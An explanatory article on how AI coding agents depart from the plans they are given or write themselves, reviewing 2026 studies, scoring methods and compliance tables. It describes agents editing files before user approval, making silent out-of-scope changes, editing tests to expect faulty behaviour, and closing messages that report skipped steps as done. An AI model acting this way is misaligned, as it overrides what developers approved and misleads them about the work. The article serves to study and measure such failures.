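# Stated Plans and Executed Actions in AI Coding Agents, and the Difference Between Plan Mode and Execute Mode

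## What is an agent's plan, and what counts as departing from it?

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that works on a software project in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, sees the result, and chooses again until it has nothing left to do. Most agents work with a plan. The tool's developers may have written one into the agent's instructions, or the agent may write its own before changing any code. Many tools also have a plan mode, in which the agent should investigate and propose without changing the project, and one or more execute modes, in which it can change files and run commands.

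The agent's actions often differ from its plan. It may skip a test it said it would write, or fix something nobody mentioned. Some of these differences are harmless, and a few improve the result, because a plan written before reading the code is partly guesswork. Others leave a developer with changes they never agreed to. A small bug fix can illustrate nearly all the terms needed to tell these cases apart.

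### One bug fix, pass by pass

Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code includes an example session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open that file or run those tests. The software around it, called the harness, does this work. The harness supplies the model with instructions and a list of tools, carries out the actions the model requests, and controls which of them may run.

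The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, here to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, and three fail. It then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, a step that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's tool. On the second pass, the model asks to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a one-line message. The loop ends because that message contains no tool call.

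Researchers call this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing the ReAct loop, and they call the full ordered record of actions and results a trajectory. The model picks each action from the text it has at that moment. That text grows as the session adds files and error messages, up to the limit of the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one query. When a session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

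Nobody in this example wrote a plan, but the run still follows a recognisable pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, in phases that "blend together". That pattern is how the agent usually behaves, whereas a plan is more definite. Developers use the word "plan" for several different things.

### What people mean by "the plan"

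One kind of plan, the instructed plan, comes from whoever wrote the prompt. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies a workflow that several research harnesses, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, put in the agent's standing instructions. The agent should navigate to the likely location of the bug, reproduce the bug with a new failing test, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. The plan is the same for every bug because its writers had not seen any particular one.

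A declared plan is one that the agent writes itself before acting. For the login bug it might have five steps:

1. Run the failing tests.
2. Read auth.ts and its test file.
3. Write a new test that reproduces the bug on its own.
4. Fix auth.ts.
5. Run the project's full test suite.

If the user reads those five lines and accepts them, they become an approved plan. The words stay the same, but the user is now relying on them, perhaps while away from the desk.

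An agent's running to-do list is another kind of plan. Codex has a built-in tool called update_plan, which appears alongside the tool for running shell commands in the tool definitions Bolin reproduces. Calling update_plan changes the list, while running a command is a separate call that goes through whether or not the list has an item for it. Claude Code has similar tools, with a status on each item that the model updates as it works. Anthropic now switches them on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. By default, users of those newer models therefore have one fewer record to check the work against. Even where the list exists, it is hard to compare with the work, because the model can rewrite it along the way, and a list that matches the finished job may have been changed to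 fit.

These kinds of plan can coexist in one session and disagree. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed recorded sessions of developers using coding agents on their own projects, and 535 of those sessions contained both a structured task list and plans in ordinary prose. Agreement between the two averaged 0.275 on F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute the disagreement mostly to timing. An agent tends to write its task list early, in the terms of the user's request, whereas it writes prose plans later, after reading some code, and they cover only the next few steps. An agent can therefore follow one of its plans while departing from the other, so any figure for how often agents "follow the plan" depends on which plan the researcher picked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the two, and they list that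 choice as a limitation.

All of these plans are ordinarily text in the model's context. Liu and colleagues call the instructed plan "advisory" and point out that nothing enforces it. The same is true of a plan the agent wrote itself. On each pass, the model reads the plan, or what is left of it after a summary, along with the rest of the context, and then produces the next tool call. The plan makes some actions more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them. The harness can refuse a tool call, but its usual rules are based on the type of tool, the command or the permission setting. These rules can block an edit, but they can't determine whether it belongs to a particular step of the plan unless a developer has written a check for that.

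### Kinds of departure

From here on, a departure means any difference between the plan and the actions taken, whether or not there was a good reason for it. An agent can depart from the five-step plan for the login bug in several ways.

The agent might skip step three and never write the new test. Liu and colleagues give a real example, in which an agent was told to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The agent spent three steps looking through files, edited the code on the fourth, and submitted the patch without reproducing the bug or testing the fix. The patch did not resolve the issue.

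Or it might do everything in a different order, fixing auth.ts first and writing the test afterwards. This is sometimes harmless, but a reproducing test is supposed to fail on the broken code, and a test that has only ever run on the repaired code gives no evidence that it can detect the bug. In another trajectory from the same study, the agent spent its first four steps trying to reproduce the bug before it had looked around the codebase. It kept having to modify its test script, later botched an edit, and left the issue unresolved. Single examples like these can't establish that working out of order caused the failure.

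Liu and colleagues do not count a return to an earlier phase as a departure from the plan, because they judge order by when each phase first appears. In the trajectory they present as compliant, the agent patched the code, tested it, patched it again to handle some corner cases, and tested again. Their rule seems right for software work, where tests often turn up something to fix.

An agent can also take steps that are not in its plan. Liu and colleagues give the example of opening a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the change, when the plan ended at validation. They say such extra actions are not necessarily bad but can be distracting.

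Replacement is harder to spot. Suppose the agent reaches step four and, instead of repairing auth.ts, edits the test file so that the tests expect the faulty behaviour. It has still run tests, read files, edited a file and run tests again, and the tests pass. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort all actions into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, before they compare plans with logs. The planned edit and the substituted edit are both "write", so their comparison, like any that uses such broad categories, finds no difference.

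An agent can also complete only part of a step. Step five was to run the full test suite, but the agent may run only the three tests that were failing at the start. A lenient reader would count that step as done and a strict one would not, which is one reason two people can disagree about whether an agent kept to its plan.

Finally, an agent can go outside the agreed scope by changing something that isn't part of the task the user gave it. For example, it might complete all five steps in order but also rename some functions in another file or upgrade a library. An added step can stay within scope if it serves that task, as an extra test of auth.ts would. The original request can set the scope just as the plan can, so an agent with no plan can still exceed it.

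How far a run seems to depart from its plan depends heavily on which plan it is compared with. Anthropic's four-pass repair is a tidy, successful bug fix. Yet Liu and colleagues count testing as reproduction or validation only when the agent has written new tests. They class running the project's existing tests as regression testing, which is outside the standard four-phase plan. Under these rules, the repair would have skipped two of the four phases and added an extra one. Their compliance score combines missing, misordered and extra phases into one number, so a low score can come from a tidy run like this as well as from a careless one.

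### Open changes, silent changes and false reports

Suppose that the agent, while reading the code, finds that the bug is in session.ts, a file that auth.ts depends on, and not in auth.ts itself. Sticking to step four would now be a mistake. If the agent writes that the cause lies elsewhere, revises the plan and then edits session.ts, it has replanned openly. If it just edits session.ts, it has departed from the plan silently. The resulting code may be identical, but only open replanning gives the developer a chance to notice the change and object to it.

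Whether an agent discloses a departure from its plan is separate from whether the departure is justified, since an agent can make a good change silently or announce a bad one. The Codex plan tool that Bolin describes has a field for an explanation, but only the plan is required, so the agent can revise the plan without giving a reason. If the user has approved a plan, announcing a change may not be enough. For example, if the user agreed to edits in auth.ts and the agent posts a message about session.ts while it is already editing, the message informs the user, if they are watching, but they have not agreed to the new edits.

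A false or misleading report is different from a departure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish three records of a session: the plan the agent stated, the log of tool calls, and the agent's closing message about what it did. The agent writes the plan and the closing message, while the harness records the log as the calls happen. A departure is a difference between the plan and the log, and a misreport is a difference between the closing message and the log, so either can occur without the other. If an agent skips the reproducing test and says so, it has departed from the plan but reported honestly. If it follows all five steps but claims that the full suite passed when two tests failed, it has kept to the plan but misreported the result. The most harmful combination for a developer is probably a skipped step that the closing message reports as done, because a reader who compares the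 message with the plan will find that they agree.

### Resources or commitments

People were studying how plans relate to action long before coding agents existed. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 Xerox research report that became an influential book in 1987, Suchman argued against the assumption that people act by carrying out plans in their heads. Suchman, an anthropologist, had studied people struggling with a photocopier whose computerised help system rested on that assumption. The report opens by contrasting two kinds of navigator. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves and stars, and can point to the destination at any time but can't describe the course. Suchman claims that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when there is a plan. Plans are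 "resources for people's practical deliberations about action". They have to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and Suchman compares them to maps, which help only a traveller who can also look at the terrain. Accounts given afterwards leave out the improvising, which makes the action look as if it had followed the plan all along.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, brought the argument into AI. Many planning systems of the time treated a plan as a program that a sophisticated planner wrote and a simple executive ran. Agre and Chapman proposed that using a plan is more like following instructions in ordinary language, where the agent consults the plan as one resource among others while "continually redeciding what to do". This is close to a literal description of the ReAct loop, in which the plan is also written in ordinary language.

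The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees with Suchman that plans are incomplete and need filling in as circumstances change, but he gives them a stronger role. For Bratman (1987), to intend something is to have a plan that one is committed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), this commitment means that people tend to keep their intentions without reopening the question, and reason from them about what to do next. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied the theory to artificial agents. There, the plan filters out options that conflict with it before the agent spends any time weighing them, and a separate override lets through surprises that are important enough. The plan no longer saves any deliberation if the override is too sensitive, and the agent fails to react to changes in the world if it is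 not sensitive enough. In the login example, the discovery about session.ts should trigger the override, but the filter should block the option of renaming functions in another file.

The basic ReAct loop has no such filter as a separate component. A coding agent follows its plan only if the plan's text influences the model's next choice strongly enough, which is closer to Suchman's account of plans. Users who approve a plan want something closer to Bratman's account, in which one benefit of commitment is that it lets people coordinate with one another. A developer who approves a five-step plan and then leaves for a meeting is relying on that commitment.

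## How often do coding agents follow a workflow they are given?

How much a developer can rely on a plan depends partly on how often agents follow the plans they have. Plans given in the instructions are the easiest to test, because a researcher can give every model the same few steps on every task and compare the runs. Liu and colleagues did this with 16,991 recorded runs of an agent fixing real bugs. They report their results as scores, which need some explanation.

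### Four models, eight plans

Every run used the SWE-agent harness with one of four models: GPT-5 mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI; DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model; DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company; and Devstral-small, a compact coding model from Mistral. The tasks were the 500 real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check whether the agent's patch works.

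SWE-agent's default instructions already contain the standard plan of navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. The researchers ran each model with that plan and with seven alternatives:

- no plan, only a request to resolve the issue;
- the standard plan without reproduction;
- the standard plan without validation;
- the standard plan with runs of the project's existing tests added at the start and the end;
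- the standard plan with a written summary of the changes added before submission;
- the standard plan with patching moved ahead of reproduction;
- the standard plan unchanged, but repeated to the model every five steps.

A model that follows the standard plan might be obeying it, or might fix bugs that way without being told to. The alternative plans change one phase at a time to help tell these apart.

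The researchers also ran the standard plan three times, and they tried the plans on 31 issues from a harder benchmark.

### Turning a run into a score

Liu and colleagues convert each run to a string of letters so they can compare it with a plan. A program labels each action N for navigation, R for reproduction, P for patching or V for validation, and uses other letters for activities outside the standard plan, such as running the project's existing tests. Suppose an agent reads the buggy file, spends two steps writing and running a failing test, edits the code, spends three steps testing the edit, edits again and tests again. This nine-step run becomes NRRPVVVPV.

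The categories are coarse. Reading an irrelevant file is still navigation, and editing the wrong function is still patching.

Three scores then compare the string with the plan:

- Phase compliance is the number of planned phases that appear at least once in the run, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Order compliance looks at the step where each planned phase first appears. It is the size of the largest group of phases whose first appearances are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
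- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases found in the plan and the run taken together. It falls below 1 when the agent does something the plan doesn't include.

The overall score, plan compliance, is the geometric mean of the three, meaning the cube root of their product:

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

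The score reaches 1 only when a run contains every planned phase and no others, and the phases first appear in the right order. A geometric mean gives the three parts equal weight and falls further than an ordinary average when one of them is very low.

Order compliance is the least obvious of the three, but an example from the paper shows how it works. The plan was to navigate, reproduce the bug, patch and validate. The agent tried to reproduce the bug at step 1, began navigating at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. In the planned order, those steps are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence, after dropping the 5, is 1, 8, 10, so three of the four phases are in order and order compliance is 3/4. No phase is missing or extra, and the overall score is about 0.91.

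In the table below, the first three runs come from the paper and the other three follow from its formulas.

| Run | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order, with some patching and validation repeated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproduction before navigation, then patch and validation | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigation and patch only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 |
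| Reproduction skipped, the rest in order | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| All four phases in order, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic's example repair of auth.ts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.58 |

Leaving out a phase lowers the score more than doing it at the wrong time, because a missing phase can't be in order either, so two of the three parts drop. The last row is more surprising, because Anthropic's example repair, which ended with passing tests, scores lower than the run that only navigated and patched, even though that run submitted an untested patch that didn't work. The repair loses points because it relied on the project's existing tests. The score therefore measures how closely a run follows one particular workflow, and is a poor guide to whether a single run was careful.

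The score also doesn't measure how much of each phase an agent did. Viewing one file once is enough for full navigation credit, and running the existing tests once lowers fidelity as much as running them twenty times. An average score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a model followed the plan in 80% of its runs. The model might have followed most of the plan every time, or the whole plan on some issues and half of it on others.

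### Behaviour under the standard plan

All four models did much of what the standard plan asked, but each departed from it differently. Devstral-small was the most consistent in following the four phases in order, and nearly always did so, but it also took many actions outside the plan, which lowered its overall score. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the four phases (its phase fidelity was 0.99), but it often skipped some of them or did them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least overall, both in covering the phases and in keeping them in order.

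GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction step and also did things outside the plan. On easier issues, where the description often shows where the bug is, it tended to patch the code right after reading it. On harder issues, it wrote a reproducing test more often and followed the plan more closely. Skipping the test on easier issues is still strictly a departure from the plan, but many programmers would do the same, since a failing test is less useful when the bug is already obvious.

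Agents skipped the reproduction phase more often than any other. Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip it, and when the two DeepSeek models attempted it, they often did so before exploring the codebase. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it is some of the best evidence that the agent repaired the right thing, and developers can't tell from the patch alone whether the agent ran one.

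The extra activity of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini was mostly running existing tests. Liu and colleagues consider this useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete. The two models therefore lost points partly for checking their work in a way the plan omitted. A team using this kind of score on its own agents would benefit from looking at the three parts separately, because a low fidelity score and a low phase score require different responses.

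Plan compliance correlated very weakly with the size of a run, at no more than 0.2, even though an agent that takes more steps has more chances to touch every phase. Run size differed greatly between models. Devstral-small averaged 86 distinct actions per run and GPT-5 mini 38, compared with 15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Harder issues and repeated runs

SWE-bench Verified is public, so models may have seen its issues, or successful repairs of them, during training. An agent that partly reproduces a repair from training could look as if it were following a plan. To check for this, Liu and colleagues also tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder issues and uses code chosen for licences that make it less likely to be in training data. Average plan compliance was 13% lower on this benchmark. The two DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort alternating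 between reading and patching, and often never reached validation.

That 13% comes from a small sample. SWE-bench Pro has 266 Python issues, but the four models could solve so few that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan, which gives 124 runs per plan setting. This selection favours easier issues, so compliance on the other 235 could well be even lower. But part of the drop may not reflect less careful work. On SWE-bench Pro, agents more often checked their patches with the project's existing tests instead of writing new ones, which the scoring rules count as one missing phase and one extra phase. The issues are also both harder and less familiar, so the comparison can't show whether difficulty or unfamiliarity caused the drop.

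Because an agent may behave differently each time it gets the same task, the researchers ran the experiment three times under the standard plan. They found statistically significant differences between runs in the set of issues solved. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 issues, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. DeepSeek-R1's outcome therefore varied on more than two in five issues. Average plan compliance hardly changed when the researchers recalculated it using only the issues with the same outcome in all three runs.

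This makes it unlikely that the differences between models are due to chance in a single batch. It is weaker evidence about individual runs, because the researchers chose the stable issues by whether the bug got fixed, and an agent can fix the same bug three times in three different ways. An agent that writes a reproducing test for one bug may therefore not write one for a similar bug.

### Newer and stronger models

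None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models might follow a workflow more closely, but the evidence on this is less complete because no later study repeats the whole design with top models.

The closest study is an August follow-up by largely the same group, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026). It tested LivePlan, a tool that watches SWE-agent as it works and intervenes when it goes wrong. The study also recorded how often the monitor caught a plan violation, which it defined more narrowly than before as patching before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, or submitting a patch without validating it. Skipping reproduction, the most common omission in the earlier study, didn't count. The table shows the share of issues on which the monitor caught at least one violation, and the share each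 model solved without the monitor.

| Model | Violations, SWE-bench Verified | Violations, SWE-bench Pro | Solved, Verified | Solved, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2% | 80.7% | 38.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 43.9% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.2% | 1.9% | 74.2% | 52.5% |

For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, violations rose steeply on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark. This is better evidence than the 13% drop that harder tasks can make agents less likely to follow a plan, because it covers the benchmark's Python issues in general rather than only 31 of them. MiniMax-M2.5, a newer model trained for coding, solved far more issues than the other two and rarely broke the plan on either benchmark, so harder tasks don't always have this effect. Compliance doesn't simply rise with skill, though. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved almost the same share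 of SWE-bench Verified, but the monitor detected violations by DeepSeek-V3 nearly four times as often. Some of those violations may be runs in which the agent gave up, since finishing without a patch counted as a violation. The monitor also blocked actions and gave advice during the runs, so these rates may not match what the agents would have done without it.

Studies of the leading commercial models use longer and more specific instructions, and have another language model grade the results. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 scenarios for Java projects, each with a task and a sequence of steps. Many came from interviews with programmers about work they had done that day or the day before. A language model played the user twice in each scenario, once neutrally and once rudely, for a total of 32 runs per agent. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored the end result separately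 from instruction compliance, which covers explicit rules, requested steps and their order.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest compliance score, 75 out of 100, when it ran in the harness that the researchers' company, Explyt, sells. In Claude Code it scored 69. GPT-5.5 scored 70, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 62 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52. Opus 4.7 scored much higher on end results, with 94 in Explyt's harness and 91 in Claude Code. It usually delivered what the user wanted, but was noticeably less reliable at following the user's steps. That gap hardly matters if the steps were only a suggestion, but it matters a good deal if one of them was to stop and wait for approval.

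The written reviews behind the scores describe failures of that kind. The judge found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had skipped or merged steps, and had edited files and run tests before the user approved the changes. Two DeepSeek models scored almost the same on overall quality, for different reasons. V4 Pro was better at pausing when told to and staying within the permitted files, while the faster V4 Flash relaxed those limits more often but finished more work. GPT-5.5 was often better than Opus 4.7 at the outward protocol, such as keeping to step boundaries and waiting for confirmation, while Opus was better at covering what the user had asked for. People could reasonably disagree about which of these counts as following the plan.

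These scores come from a small sample and depend on a language model's judgement. Podivilov and colleagues had only informal evidence that their judge agrees with people. When GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of runs, they picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. The judge grades whole runs on a short scale, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that the agent followed 75% of its steps. I would trust the ranking of models whose scores are far apart, and the descriptions of what went wrong, more than a gap of a few points.

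### Obedience or habit

An agent could score high on any of these measures without being influenced by the plan. The standard plan describes ordinary good practice, and a model that learned to fix bugs from thousands of examples may work that way without being told. The simplest test is to remove the plan and see how the agent's behavior changes.

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, compared how 19 combinations of model and harness performed with and without "skills", which are reusable files of written workflows and conventions for agents. The researchers, who work at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills, generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 real skills. Each agent attempted every task both ways, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the work against a hidden list of the skill's requirements. For example,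 one skill tells the agent to use the current command for the Hugging Face model library instead of an outdated one. Without the skill, the agent reliably used the outdated command.

| Model | Instruction score without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.0 | 77.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 |

Opus 4.8 met most of the requirements when it had the skill, but it still earned about two-thirds as many points without it, either because the task suggested what to do or because the model works that way by default. The instructions added 28 points for Opus 4.8 and only 11 for Kimi K2.6. The gain was largest for skills that spell out a procedure, such as converting media files, and smallest for skills about testing and code quality, which mostly state general principles. The conditions were favourable because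 the researchers told each agent that a relevant skill was installed. The scores also combine required steps with details such as library choices and naming, so they don't measure whether agents keep phases in order.

The altered plans in the SWE-agent study allow a similar check on phases. When Liu and colleagues took reproduction out of the plan, a model that was simply following instructions should have stopped doing it. The table gives the average scores for the shortened plan, with runs that fixed the bug before the slash and runs that didn't after it:

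| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Devstral-small | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.76 |

Devstral-small covered all three remaining phases in nearly every run, but its fidelity fell to just over half because it kept writing reproduction tests that were not in the plan. It also mostly kept to the four-phase workflow when it had no plan, so its good record under the standard plan is weak evidence that it was following the plan. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but on average it completed only two of the three phases, even though the plan was now shorter.

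DeepSeek-R1's scores need a separate explanation because, on 349 issues under this plan, it wrote its tool calls as plain text that the harness couldn't execute, and the run ended after repeated errors. A run that breaks down after a few steps gets a low compliance score, as does one where the agent deliberately skips steps, even though the agent in the broken run had no chance to follow the rest of the plan.

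Other evidence suggests that agents have settled ways of working. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which compared successful and failed runs, found that how much an agent reads before editing, how soon it patches and how much it validates depend on the agent and vary little with task complexity. GPT-5 mini's habit of reproducing only the harder bugs may be compatible with this finding, though it seems to contradict it, because reproduction isn't one of the three habits tracked. If such habits are typical, an agent's score under a given plan will depend heavily on how closely the plan matches them.

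Outside benchmarks, developers give agents standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of such files from 268 code repositories, and 6,541 commits that agents made under them. They turned individual instructions into small programs that check whether a commit follows the instruction. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. Compliance varied with the kind of instruction and the agent.

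Commits can't show the order in which an agent worked or whether it ran a test and then deleted it, so this study provides little evidence about whether agents follow workflows. It also doesn't show how many of the instructions agents would have followed without being told. The split still matters in everyday use because it means an average can mislead. A developer who sees an agent follow nine lines of an instruction file learns little about whether it will follow the tenth, and has to check that one separately.

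## How often do agents carry out plans they wrote themselves?

Liu and colleagues tested the same four-phase workflow on all 500 issues, so an agent that skipped part of it may have judged correctly that its bug didn't need that part. Skipping part of a declared plan is harder to justify, because the agent wrote the plan for that specific task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry out these plans. On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept fully to their own plans in fewer than half of runs, and for bug fixes they did so in about a quarter at best. How serious this is depends on what the researchers counted as keeping to a plan.

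### A plan handed over as text

Oota and colleagues ran the same models under three arrangements. In the first, the agent works in a ReAct loop with no written plan. In the second, called Plan+ReAct, the model writes a plan and the harness adds it as text to the same loop. The third replaces the loop with software built to carry out each kind of plan. Plan+ReAct is the most relevant here because coding agents usually receive declared plans in the same way, as text that nothing enforces.

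Before writing the plan, the model picks one of four "planning modes". These are ways of organising the work and have nothing to do with the plan mode of a coding tool. The researchers' prompts include an example of each from SWE-bench Verified:

- A predefined plan is a complete list of steps that the agent will not revise. One such plan deals with a crash in the web framework Django, which happened when a computer with non-English characters in its name sent an email. The plan is to find the code that uses the name, convert the name to a safe form, and look for other places that need the same change.
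- A sequential plan is also a list, but the agent looks at the result of each step and may change the rest. To make a class of ordered sets reversible, the agent plans to find the class, read it, add a method and check the edit.
- A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals and then into smaller steps. The example has four subgoals (reproduce the bug, find its cause, fix it and verify the fix), with eleven steps under them.
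- A search plan lists competing approaches, such as three different fixes for the same fault, for the agent to try and compare.

The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, which are fast or fairly small and not their makers' strongest. Besides the 500 GitHub issues, they attempted 134 household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text, as well as 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web and 204 from WebArena. The researchers ran the experiment three times.

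Two features of the setup made plans harder to finish, especially on coding tasks. Agents could take at most 24 steps per task, but in Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini averaged 38 distinct actions per run on the same issues. The researchers also blocked agents from running tests on SWE-bench. Four of the eleven steps in the hierarchical example involve running tests, so an agent with that plan could not have completed it.

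### How the verifier matches steps to actions

A rule-based program, the verifier, compares each plan with the log of actions. It first removes any text that doesn't call for an action. It then looks for an action that matches each remaining step's purpose and object, using separate rules for each benchmark. A run passes only if every step the program can check has a matching action and the matches come in the planned order, though other actions may come in between.

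In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It went to two countertops, took the mug from the second, and did the rest as planned. All six steps match, because the extra trip doesn't count against it. If the agent had skipped the cleaning, the whole run would have counted as a failure. This scoring is much stricter than Liu and colleagues', which can still give 0.83 out of 1 to a run that skips one of four phases.

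The verifier therefore catches skipped and misordered steps but not added ones. An agent that carried out all five steps of the login plan and then renamed functions in another file would pass. An agent that traced the login bug to session.ts, announced a new plan and fixed the bug there would probably fail, because nothing it did matches the step of fixing auth.ts. The published rule does not allow for replanning, even in sequential plans, which the agent may revise as it learns more. DeepSeek chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 household tasks, so it may have used its plan as intended in some of the runs that failed.

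As with the four-phase workflow, passing doesn't prove that the plan guided the agent, because the mug task requires most of those six steps in that order anyway. The verifier checks only whether the agent attempted an action at the right point, not whether the action worked.

### Shares by benchmark, model and plan length

The table shows the percentage of Plan+ReAct runs that passed, first for all plans and then by the number of steps in the plan.

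| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 3 or fewer | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
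| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

Agents followed short plans far more often than long ones. On ALFWorld, the share of plans they followed fell from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for six or seven, and to almost nothing beyond that. They followed plans of more than ten steps least often, with none followed on ALFWorld and at most 4% on SWE-bench, although some of these groups are small. Even when bug-fix plans had three steps or fewer, every model followed fewer than half of them.

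Part of this decline is expected because longer plans have more steps that can go wrong. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's drop between plans of four or five steps and plans of six or seven is close to what a constant chance per step would produce. The other two models' completion rates fell faster. With a constant chance per step, Gemma's rate would have fallen from 50% to about 36%, but it fell to 5%, so each step was more likely to be missed or done out of order when the plan was longer.

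Longer plans also tend to be hierarchical rather than sequential. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept to 49% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, but fewer than 1% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged ten. The study can't fully separate the effect of length from the effects of nesting and task difficulty, since models may write longer plans for harder tasks.

The mix of plans also distorts comparisons between models. On Mind2Web, Gemma followed the smallest share of its plans overall, 28% to DeepSeek's 45%, but it followed 70% of its sequential plans and DeepSeek only 57%. Gemma's overall figure is low largely because it chose hierarchical plans for more than three-quarters of the tasks and followed 23% of those. Its sequential plans were also shorter, averaging 2.8 steps to DeepSeek's 4.1. These results are therefore weak evidence of which model is more faithful to a given plan.

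The kind of plan made less difference for bug fixes. DeepSeek followed 30% of its predefined plans, 23% of its sequential plans and 17% of its few hierarchical plans. Qwen's rates were slightly lower, with the three kinds in the same order. Fixing the list of steps in advance may have helped a little on code, but on Mind2Web both models followed sequential plans about twice as often as predefined ones.

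Oota and colleagues give a different range in their abstract, 22–45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench together. That range fits eight of the results in their table but seems to leave out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. With that result included, the range is 12–45%.

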